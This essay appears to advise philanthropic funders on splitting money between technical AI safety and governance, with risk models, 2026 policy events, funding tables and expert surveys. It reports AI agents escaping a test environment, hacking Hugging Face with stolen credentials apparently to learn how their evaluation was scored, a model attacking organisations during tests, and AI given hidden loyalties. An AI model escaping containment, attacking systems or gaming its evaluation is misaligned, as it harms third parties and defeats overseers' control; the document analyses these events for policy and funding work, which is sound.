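- Countries are in conflict, or each waits for the others to bear the cost.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

AI could meet all five, so the general bias is only a weak reason to expect a good response to it.

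### What each mistake does to a budget

Let *q* be the chance that governments act in time without any further campaigning. Then

Total risk = *q* × (risk if they act) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if they don't)

Suppose the risk of takeover is 10% if governments act and 50% if they don't. A funder can pay for a campaign that would get governments to act in one in ten of the cases where they would otherwise do nothing. Or she can pay for experts who improve whatever governments do, cutting the risk if they act from 10% to 5%.

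| Chance that governments act anyway | Total risk | Reduction from the campaign | Reduction from a better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 30% | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 18% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |

Someone with sleepwalk bias might put *q* at 20% when it is 80%. She would overestimate the risk by 24 points and choose the campaign, although improving the response would do five times as much good. Someone who makes the opposite mistake would underestimate the risk by the same amount and neglect the campaign when it is most valuable. If governments would act anyway, campaigners can add less, but people who can influence the form of that action can add more. Some of those people are engineers, because regulators need working tests and monitoring equipment.

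A funder can also be right that governments will act but wrong about how well. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% without government action, an 80% chance of action that lowers it to 40% gives an overall risk of 42%. A 20% chance of more competent action that lowers it to 10% gives the same overall risk. The two cases need different grants, and a funder can't distinguish them from the overall risk alone.

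### Official responses in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 were a test of both mistakes. On 21 July OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press report by Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its own model had attacked three organisations during tests.

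California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the company is a "public nuisance" under state law because it endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents. But the case is only weeks old, and a court may take years to decide it.

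The European Union has had powers to enforce its AI Act against developers of the most capable models since 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission was still assessing the replies. The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, and could eventually fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

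But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers this. If the companies win that argument, the EU will have strong powers over the models they sell but weak powers over internal testing.

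The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the ones Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form a safety monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors' conclusions.

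Congress has moved from general alarm to detailed bills. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus, with President Trump opposed to regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

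| Proposal | Who would test models | What sets it apart | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release | Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm that models do to third parties | Two Democrats and a Republican |

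None of the three bills is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when a new Congress convenes in January. The SAFE AI Act is the only one that directly addresses automated AI research, and it would let the regulator require human oversight of that research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, so the emergency orders might be the only part of the law in force when that AI arrives.

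*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of international principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants these principles to come before a British AI law. The compact could give governments a shared definition of an incident worth reporting, but it is still a proposal, with no agreed text or means of enforcement.

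The fastest intervention of the year came on 12 June, before the Hugging Face attack, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company said it would have to disable both models for every customer (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

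Governments did act in 2026. The US government took two leading models off the market with a single order, and within five months of OpenAI's announcement a large state had sued and the EU had made formal demands. Anyone who had assumed complete passivity should raise *q*. But these events are weak evidence of competence. The June order concerned who could use the models and did nothing about what the models might do inside Anthropic. Taken literally, it would also have kept any foreign safety researchers at the company, and the British government's testers, from working with the models. The measures that address misalignment most directly are the bills, which have no legal force.

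### What forecasters, officials and voters expect

In the Wave 9 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, safety concerns will lead the US, the UK or the EU to restrict an AI system's first public release. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint would replace official orders, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

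The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order to Anthropic. That order didn't count as the event in the question, because both models were already on the market. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, at the US government's request, comes closer, though it is debatable whether complying with a request counts as facing a restriction. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. All this suggests a probability above 50%.

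Even if a restriction were certain to pass, it would reduce takeover risk only partly, because models can do harm before they are sold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and a company can use a model for its own research for months before it asks to sell it. A funder should therefore use the chance that governments will control training and internal use as *q*, rather than the forecast. That chance is presumably lower, and nobody on the panel estimated it.

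The people who would advise on such controls are already concerned. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, describes a survey run from 30 April to 15 July. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials, and 93% had worked on AI policy. Most expected AI with general human-level abilities within a few years. More than half said the risk that people lose control of AI, possibly catastrophically, had reached or passed the level they considered acceptable.

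That is evidence that officials can see the danger, but not of what they would do about it. Most of the same respondents named misuse by adversaries among the leading threats to the United States, and an official with that priority might respond to a frightening new model by keeping it from China and developing it faster at home. The June order supports advice given at the survey's launch by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He said that because Congress is slow, people should study what the government can do with its existing powers.

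Voters want action too. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was moving too fast. About eight in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 53% of Republicans said the government has done too little, and in a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails.

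These answers didn't require respondents to give anything up, and hardly anyone opposes human control in the abstract. Pollsters would learn more about political will by asking whether people would support a two-year delay that also postponed new medicines, or one that China had refused to join. In a Pew study, 67% of Americans also had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI (University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*). Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of helping China, and 67% of adults in the October poll disapproved of how he handles AI.

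Voters' indifference is now the least plausible of Schubert's five conditions. The danger is also easier to see than it was a year ago, though partly because companies chose to disclose their own failures. Rivalry with China is as strong as ever, and a one-year takeoff could be over before an 18-month delay in a new law ended. The most likely failure is therefore a late or misdirected response, and a funder who agrees should spend more on preparing good measures than on raising alarm.

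### How government involvement can raise the risk

Governments can make an AI race worse. If officials see a dangerous model and conclude that AI will decide the balance of military power, they may give developers money, electricity and protection from regulation so that their country develops powerful AI first. Each rival then has less time for safety work. This could happen even if every official took misalignment seriously, because they might fear a foreign government's AI more than their own.

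Secrecy is another danger. The public learned about the July attack because OpenAI announced it, and METR could investigate because OpenAI gave it access. A government that classified the work could stop such announcements and investigations. Classification would make the models harder for spies to steal, but fewer outsiders could notice that a safety test was badly designed or that officials had ignored a warning.

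Governments can clash with AI developers over the developers' limits on military use. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes one case in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

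The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The government has a serious point, since an army can't rely on a tool that its supplier might change during a war. But developers use the same ability to correct a misaligned model after release. If governments make companies give it up, someone else must be able and willing to make those corrections. The case also makes it more expensive for a company to refuse a government customer, which makes plans that depend on companies' restraint less reliable.

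### One Western AI project or several

A government could go further and merge its country's leading AI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares that with letting several compete.

The case for merging AI developers into a single project is substantial. Companies that no longer compete have less reason to skip safety work. A single project could pool their chips, build a longer lead over China and use that lead to pause at the most dangerous stage. It would have government help with security, and spies would have fewer organisations to break into. Merging also reduces the number of developers that all have to be careful. In the earlier example, three fairly careful developers had only a 73% chance of all using a safety method, so a single project would be safer if its chance of using the method were above 73%. A merger might also slow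 AI down through bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas, which would give safety researchers more time.

Forethought finds complications in nearly every part of this case. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American project's models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find pausing politically harder, even with a long lead. Competition has some safety benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A government could also regulate several companies, or pay for their security, without merging them.

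The main objection to merging AI projects is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies can expose each other's misconduct, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its most capable AI for itself and the government. A few people could then use it to seize permanent control, perhaps by giving the systems hidden loyalties that nobody outside had the expertise to detect. Rules could require the project to share access and submit to checks, but whoever controlled the project might be able to drop them. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, and it says nobody should be very confident that merging would be good.

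The probability of takeover can change whether merging is worthwhile. Suppose that merging removes a fifth of the takeover risk but adds three percentage points to the chance of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Merging then reduces the overall danger only if the takeover risk is above 15%. At 30%, it removes six points of takeover risk and adds three of dictatorship risk, while at 10% it removes only two and still adds three. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%, and accepts that a higher figure could outweigh its concern about concentrated power. But a higher probability favors merging only if merging reduces takeover risk. If merging would instead increase that risk by intensifying a race with China, a higher probability is a reason to oppose it more strongly.

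Forethought also rejects the argument that one project is inevitable. Training costs may push companies to combine, but if the revenue is more than twice the cost, there is room for a second project. Governments can also get what they need through contracts, as they do with makers of fighter aircraft. Forethought thinks how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue under a body that must approve any much larger training run. In a later note, a Forethought researcher tentatively favours an international project, which would spread control across governments but require them to agree.

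This gives funders a reason to pay for work that helps whether there is one AI project or several, such as better security and ways to detect hidden loyalties. Both are technical and make government involvement less dangerous.

### Questions for estimating likelihood and direction

Estimating only the likelihood of government action can lead a funder to pay for harm. Suppose a useful response cuts the risk by 20 percentage points compared with doing nothing, and a harmful one raises it by 10. A campaign for action in general then reduces the expected risk only if more than a third of the responses it produces are useful. These questions bear mainly on how likely a response is:

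- Does an official already have the legal power to act? Existing powers are a better guide to what governments can do in a crisis than bills that have yet to pass.
- Who could block the measure, and what would persuade them? Public support matters less if a president can veto the law and has no election to fight.
- Will officials learn of the danger in time? If they depend on companies to report their own failures, the chance of a timely response is lower than their level of concern suggests.
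- When would the measure take effect? A funder should compare that date with her own forecast for automated AI research, and give little credit to a law that starts later.

These bear mainly on whether the response would help:

- Which danger do officials have in mind? Measures against foreign users or terrorists may leave a misaligned system inside a company untouched.
- Does the measure cover training and internal use, or only release?
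- Who would lose access to the models? The answer may include the safety researchers and outside testers whose work the government needs.
- How would China respond? A limit that it can verify and match could slow both countries, while an attempt to gain a decisive lead could speed both up.
- Who could correct the policy if it went wrong? Courts, legislators and independent experts can do so only while they still have enough information and authority to challenge the people in charge.

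## Counting current effort and where experts want more

Funders and researchers tend to take the best opportunities first, so the next grant in a crowded field usually achieves less than the last one. Suppose every doubling of spending on a field removes one percentage point of risk. Doubling a $100 million field costs $100 million and doubling an $800 million field costs $800 million, so the next dollar removes eight times as much risk in the smaller field. On this assumption, a funder should favour the smaller field until both have equal funding. If each doubling of technical work removed three times as much risk as each doubling of governance work, the funder should aim for technical work to have three times as much funding as governance.

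A field can also be too small for the next grant to achieve much. The first engineer who designs equipment for verifying a chip agreement can't do much until diplomats want the equipment and chip makers are willing to install it.

### How many people do each kind of work

The most detailed headcount is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025. The analysis used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its website.

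| | Technical safety | Governance and other non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2022 | about 300 | about 100 |
| Staff in September 2025 | 620 | 489 |
| Of these, in leading AI companies | 90 | 20 |
| Of these, in the main British, EU and US government institutes | 50 | 85 |

Governance seems to have almost caught up with technical safety, but organisations that already existed in 2022 employ about 290 of the 489 people. Either those organisations roughly tripled in three years or the 2022 count missed many of their staff. In the author's fitted curve, technical staff grow by 21% a year, which would bring them to nearly 800 today.

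The figures for company teams look much too low. They include only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, and the governance list omits Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people who work on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She meant this as a criticism, but a full flight could carry 300 people, more than three times the 90 in the table. Replacing 90 with 300 would bring the technical total to about 830. Some of the 300 may work on problems that have little to do with takeover, such as chatbots' effects on mental health.

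Universities are another gap. One academic who works on technical safety commented that the author had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many other people do similar work. Chinese research institutes are also largely missing. The overcounts seem smaller. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 governance staff, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI.

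Many of the people in both columns don't work on misalignment. The technical column includes people who work on preventing misuse, such as by stopping users from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous instructions. The governance column includes forecasters, grantmakers and groups that mostly study the harm AI does now. Only 79 of its 489 people work at organisations that the author classes as advocacy. A funder can conclude that the two fields employ broadly similar numbers of people, perhaps within a factor of two, but the count is too rough to show that either is short of staff.

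### How much money funders give

Philanthropic funding has grown much faster than the headcount. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The head of its AI safety grantmaking reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it had committed $352 million in August alone.

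Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, compares the main funders. Manifund is itself a platform for funding such projects.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated focus within AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
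| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to large donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | International cooperation, and safety and governance work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk, including ways to restrict AI |
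| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Various |
| Total | about $570m | about $1,850m | |

The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other. They also mix grants with plans. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants, and Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. But even without these two organisations, the total nearly triples, from about $510 million to $1,400 million.

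Neither Coefficient Giving nor Manifund breaks its funding down into technical and governance work. Coefficient Giving's totals leave out its policy programme, for which it gives no figure. The largest grants it describes suggest that it leans towards technical work. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and appears in both lists of the headcount. Several backers outside the table also fund research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a £27 million fund for alignment research, which has announced its first 60 grants. The chip maker NVIDIA has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain.

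Technical work probably gets a larger share of the money than of the people, because its researchers need computing power and Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for more of it. A funder who compares only dollars will therefore overestimate how far technical researchers outnumber governance researchers. The dollar figures also leave out government budgets and AI companies' spending on their own safety work, such as the extra computing power OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

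### How opposing lobbyists change the governance figure

Governance workers often have opponents who are paid to stop them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post arguing for more advocacy, notes that in 2023 industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did.

Suppose each side's influence on a law equals its share of the total effort. The table shows how much influence campaigners would gain by doubling their effort, for different levels of opposing effort.

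| Opponents' effort, compared with campaigners' | Campaigners' influence now | After they double their effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 91% | 95% | 4 points |
| Equal | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Seven times | 12.5% | 22% | 10 points |

Heavy lobbying means that 489 governance workers have much less influence than you would expect from their number, but it doesn't mean that adding another would do more good. In a contest with lobbyists, an extra campaigner helps most when the sides are evenly matched, and doesn't help at all if opponents respond to each new campaigner by hiring seven more lobbyists.

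The number of meetings is a crude measure of opposition to safety rules, because companies meet officials about many other things and some companies want such rules. Anthropic, for example, has asked for mandatory testing. A funder considering a particular bill would learn more by counting who is working for and against it.

### When money has to wait for people

A field with plenty of money can still be short of people who can spend it well. In the spring 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a team leader at Coefficient Giving expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million, and possibly more than $100 million, in their first year. If the organisation hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving's main constraint was still staff time in September.

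A reader who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. He named five organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The team leader replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want money from other sources, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting for someone to review their plans.

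These reasons affect how much a smaller donor's grant achieves. An independent auditor that needs several sources of money may gain a lot from her grant, while an organisation awaiting review may soon get the same amount from Coefficient Giving anyway, in which case her grant only speeds up the work by a few months.

Technical safety and governance work may both receive much more money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that new philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year across all causes, and models how much of it could reach AI safety. Most of it would go elsewhere or arrive slowly. But if even a few per cent arrived, both fields would be limited by a shortage of experienced managers and well-designed projects. A funder who expects this should pay now for what takes years to build, such as research teams and experts whom officials trust.

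### The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers asked that year's attendees how large the risk was and where more resources should go. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. Respondents understood disempowerment differently, and one didn't count a future in which people no longer rule but their considered preferences still shape what happens. The question covered every cause, so the 25% includes the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as from misaligned AI.

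The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", people who work on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems. The scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Work on making the long-term future good, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources.

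Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies ranked highest, followed by US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

Respondents' views on how many resources should go to work on misaligned takeover depended on when they expected artificial general intelligence, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who saw a 50% chance of it arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer and account for almost all of the negative average.

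The organisers didn't ask people to explain this split. One possible reason is that respondents who expect AI soon doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time, while those who expect it later think AI companies will solve it as part of their normal work. People who expect AI sooner also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so general pessimism probably doesn't explain the whole split.

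### Criticisms of the survey and the organisers' reply

When the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they held similar views. He guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another reader listed five other schools of thought, including MIRI, campaigners who want to pause AI, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

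The first reader also thought the reading list had influenced the answers. Before the summit, several respected people had called for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover in memos that the organisers recommended. If attendees read the memos before answering the survey, the +0.78 result might mostly show that the memos were persuasive.

An organiser accepted that the group was selected and that some people answered the survey after reading the memos. But the organisers soon began ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and those about the dangers of aligned AI were popular. The organiser also thought many attendees had considered these questions long before, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. This defence is reasonable, but the organiser didn't have full data on who had read what. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a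 better test.

The resource question is also ambiguous about whether the total budget is fixed. Some respondents may have answered "more" for everything because they wanted the whole field to grow. Others may have assumed a fixed budget and so had to answer "less" for something. A respondent who thinks every problem deserves more money could therefore give misaligned takeover a +1 if they assumed the budget could grow, but a −1 if they assumed it was fixed.

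The average of −0.14 is too small to rely on given this ambiguity. Across 59 people it totals about −8, so the average would have been zero if eight people had answered one step higher. The gap of 0.92 between human takeover and misaligned takeover is more reliable, because under either reading of the question people could still show which problem they would favour. The complaint about the memos still applies to this gap.

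### High risk estimates without a call for more research

These respondents put the risk far above the 1% to 10% chance of misaligned takeover that the expert surveys implied, but few chose technical research as a priority for new money. They evidently didn't see a high probability of catastrophe as a reason for more research. Many seem to have considered what was missing, and in memos for the summit, attendees asked for stronger oversight of companies' voluntary safety promises and for plans to use in a crisis.

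Technical research's tenth place is weaker evidence about its value than it seems. Respondents could pick only three options, so someone who ranked research fourth looks the same as someone who ranked it last. The question was also about additional resources, so a respondent could think that technical research prevents more harm than anything else and still believe that it already has enough money. A low score for misaligned takeover isn't specific to research either, since campaigners for a slowdown work on the same problem. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause to have its own category, and would have rated it "much more".

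The published results also don't show whether the nine most worried respondents, who put the risk at 70% or more, favoured technical research more or less than the rest did. The split over dates weakly suggests that more worried respondents wanted more work of some kind on misalignment.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites the survey to argue that additional effort does more good in advocacy than in research. The survey is decent evidence that many experienced people believe this, but not that advocacy works. Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going, and those who think it is going badly have a stronger reason to fund research. The post also makes the more specific claim that policymakers worry about the wrong risks. The national security survey supports this, so campaigners have reason to explain misalignment in particular to officials.

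Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and training are on track to roughly triple this year. Anyone who thought in February that technical research had enough money has more reason to think so now. But the summer's break-ins showed that developers couldn't reliably contain their own agents, which may have persuaded some respondents that the technical problems are worse than they had thought.

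### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study by MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed a larger and broader group of experts and asked them to assume AI would stay on its current path. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and other organisations. They answered in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

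The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert judged the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming no additional efforts to reduce the risks, and once assuming that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts.

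| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new efforts | With practical efforts | Reduction as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

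Without new efforts, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With such efforts, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.

Experts expected the risk from competition, which is mainly a governance problem, to fall by a larger proportion than any other risk in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn that high risks have more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean a risk is easy to reduce. That can't be the whole explanation, because competition starts with the lowest figure in the table. But the researchers didn't say what "practical efforts" would include, so experts may have had different measures in mind, such as a treaty or better incident reports.

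The category closest to misalignment is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, but its 17% covers more than takeover. A misaligned trading system that lost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, even if its owners switched it off the same day. One expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database, then imagined the same happening to a national database of airline passengers. Another expected economic and social damage from many narrow systems with slightly wrong aims, rather than a takeover by one superintelligent system.

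A funder can't get a better figure by adding categories together, because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from malicious users and ordinary failures as well as from misaligned systems. Competition is mostly a cause of other disasters, not a separate kind. The experts may also be unusually worried, since many volunteered for the study and they rated only the risks in their own areas.

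The study's findings on responsibility are clearer. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts' median responsibility ratings were 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI on nearly all the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Ratings for the general public were mostly 2 or 3, although experts considered the public among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer slowing down for safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. They therefore doubt that voluntary action will be enough, and suggest regulation, liability for harm and compulsory insurance to make developers bear more of the cost of the risks they create.

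The experts weren't asked which measures would work or what each would cost, so a donor can't tell from their ratings where her money would do the most good. If developers are responsible for testing their models, a donor who pays for the tests may only save the developers money. She could do more by supporting rules that require developers to pay for the tests themselves.

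## A worked allocation and how to check it

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend this year on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. It wants to divide the money between technical safety and governance so that the last dollar in each field lowers the risk equally. Otherwise, it could lower the risk further by moving money to the field where an extra dollar does more.

The calculation uses the earlier two-quantity model, in which *s* is the chance that a working safety method exists in time and *a* is the chance that every developer who matters adopts it. Not every missing or unused method leads to takeover, so the model also needs *f*, the share of such failures that do:

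Risk of takeover = *f* × (1 − *s* × *a*)

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misaligned takeover | 10% | Top of the range implied by expert surveys |
| *s* | 60% | Assumed |
| *a* | 50% | Assumed |
| *f* | 1 in 7 | Follows from the three figures above |
| Other funders' spending | $1,400 million a year | Manifund's 2026 total without the two least certain funders |
| Technical part of that spending | $900 million | Assumed |
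| Governance part | $500 million | Assumed |
| Gain from doubling technical spending | 10 points on *s* | Assumed |
| Gain from doubling governance spending | 4 points on *a*, and 1 point on *s* by winning researchers more time | Assumed |

Takeoff speed and government action have no separate rows because they affect the allocation through *s*, *a* and the gains from spending. The assumed gains put the two fields almost in balance at the start, so the effect of each later change is easy to see.

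The idea that every doubling brings the same gain comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who calls it the law of logarithmic returns in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He applies it to research and to lobbying for a range of related policies. For example, he notes that US spending on new drugs has grown exponentially while the number of approved drugs has risen roughly linearly. The law is only an approximation, and *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the exception of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last.

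### Finding the split

An extra dollar of technical work lowers the risk in proportion to *a* × 10, divided by what everyone already spends on technical work. For governance, the gain is proportional to *s* × 4 + *a* × 1, divided by existing governance spending. With the inputs above, the two numerators are 5 and 2.9. The last dollars are therefore equally useful when

Technical spending ÷ governance spending = 5 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 1.72

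The foundation's money brings the two fields' total to $1,500 million, which this ratio divides into $949 million for technical work and $551 million for governance. The foundation should therefore give $49 million to technical work and $51 million to governance. Together these grants lower the risk from 10% to about 9.89%.

The exact split hardly matters in this case. If the foundation gave everything to either field, it would lose less than 4% of the benefit. Its $100 million adds only 7% to what others spend, so its giving barely lowers the returns in either field. For the same reason, a modest change in the inputs can make it best to give the whole $100 million to one field.

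### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change from the starting case | Technical / governance, $ million | Fall in risk, percentage points | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 / 51 | 0.113 | |
| Risk of 2% | 49 / 51 | 0.023 | Only the total worth spending |
| Risk of 50% | 49 / 51 | 0.563 | Only the total worth spending |
| Fast takeoff: *s* is 40%, and doubling governance spending adds 2 points to *s* | 87 / 13 | 0.109 | Mainly the split |
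| Slow takeoff: *s* is 80%, and doubling governance spending adds half a point to *s* | 0 / 100 | 0.130 | Both |
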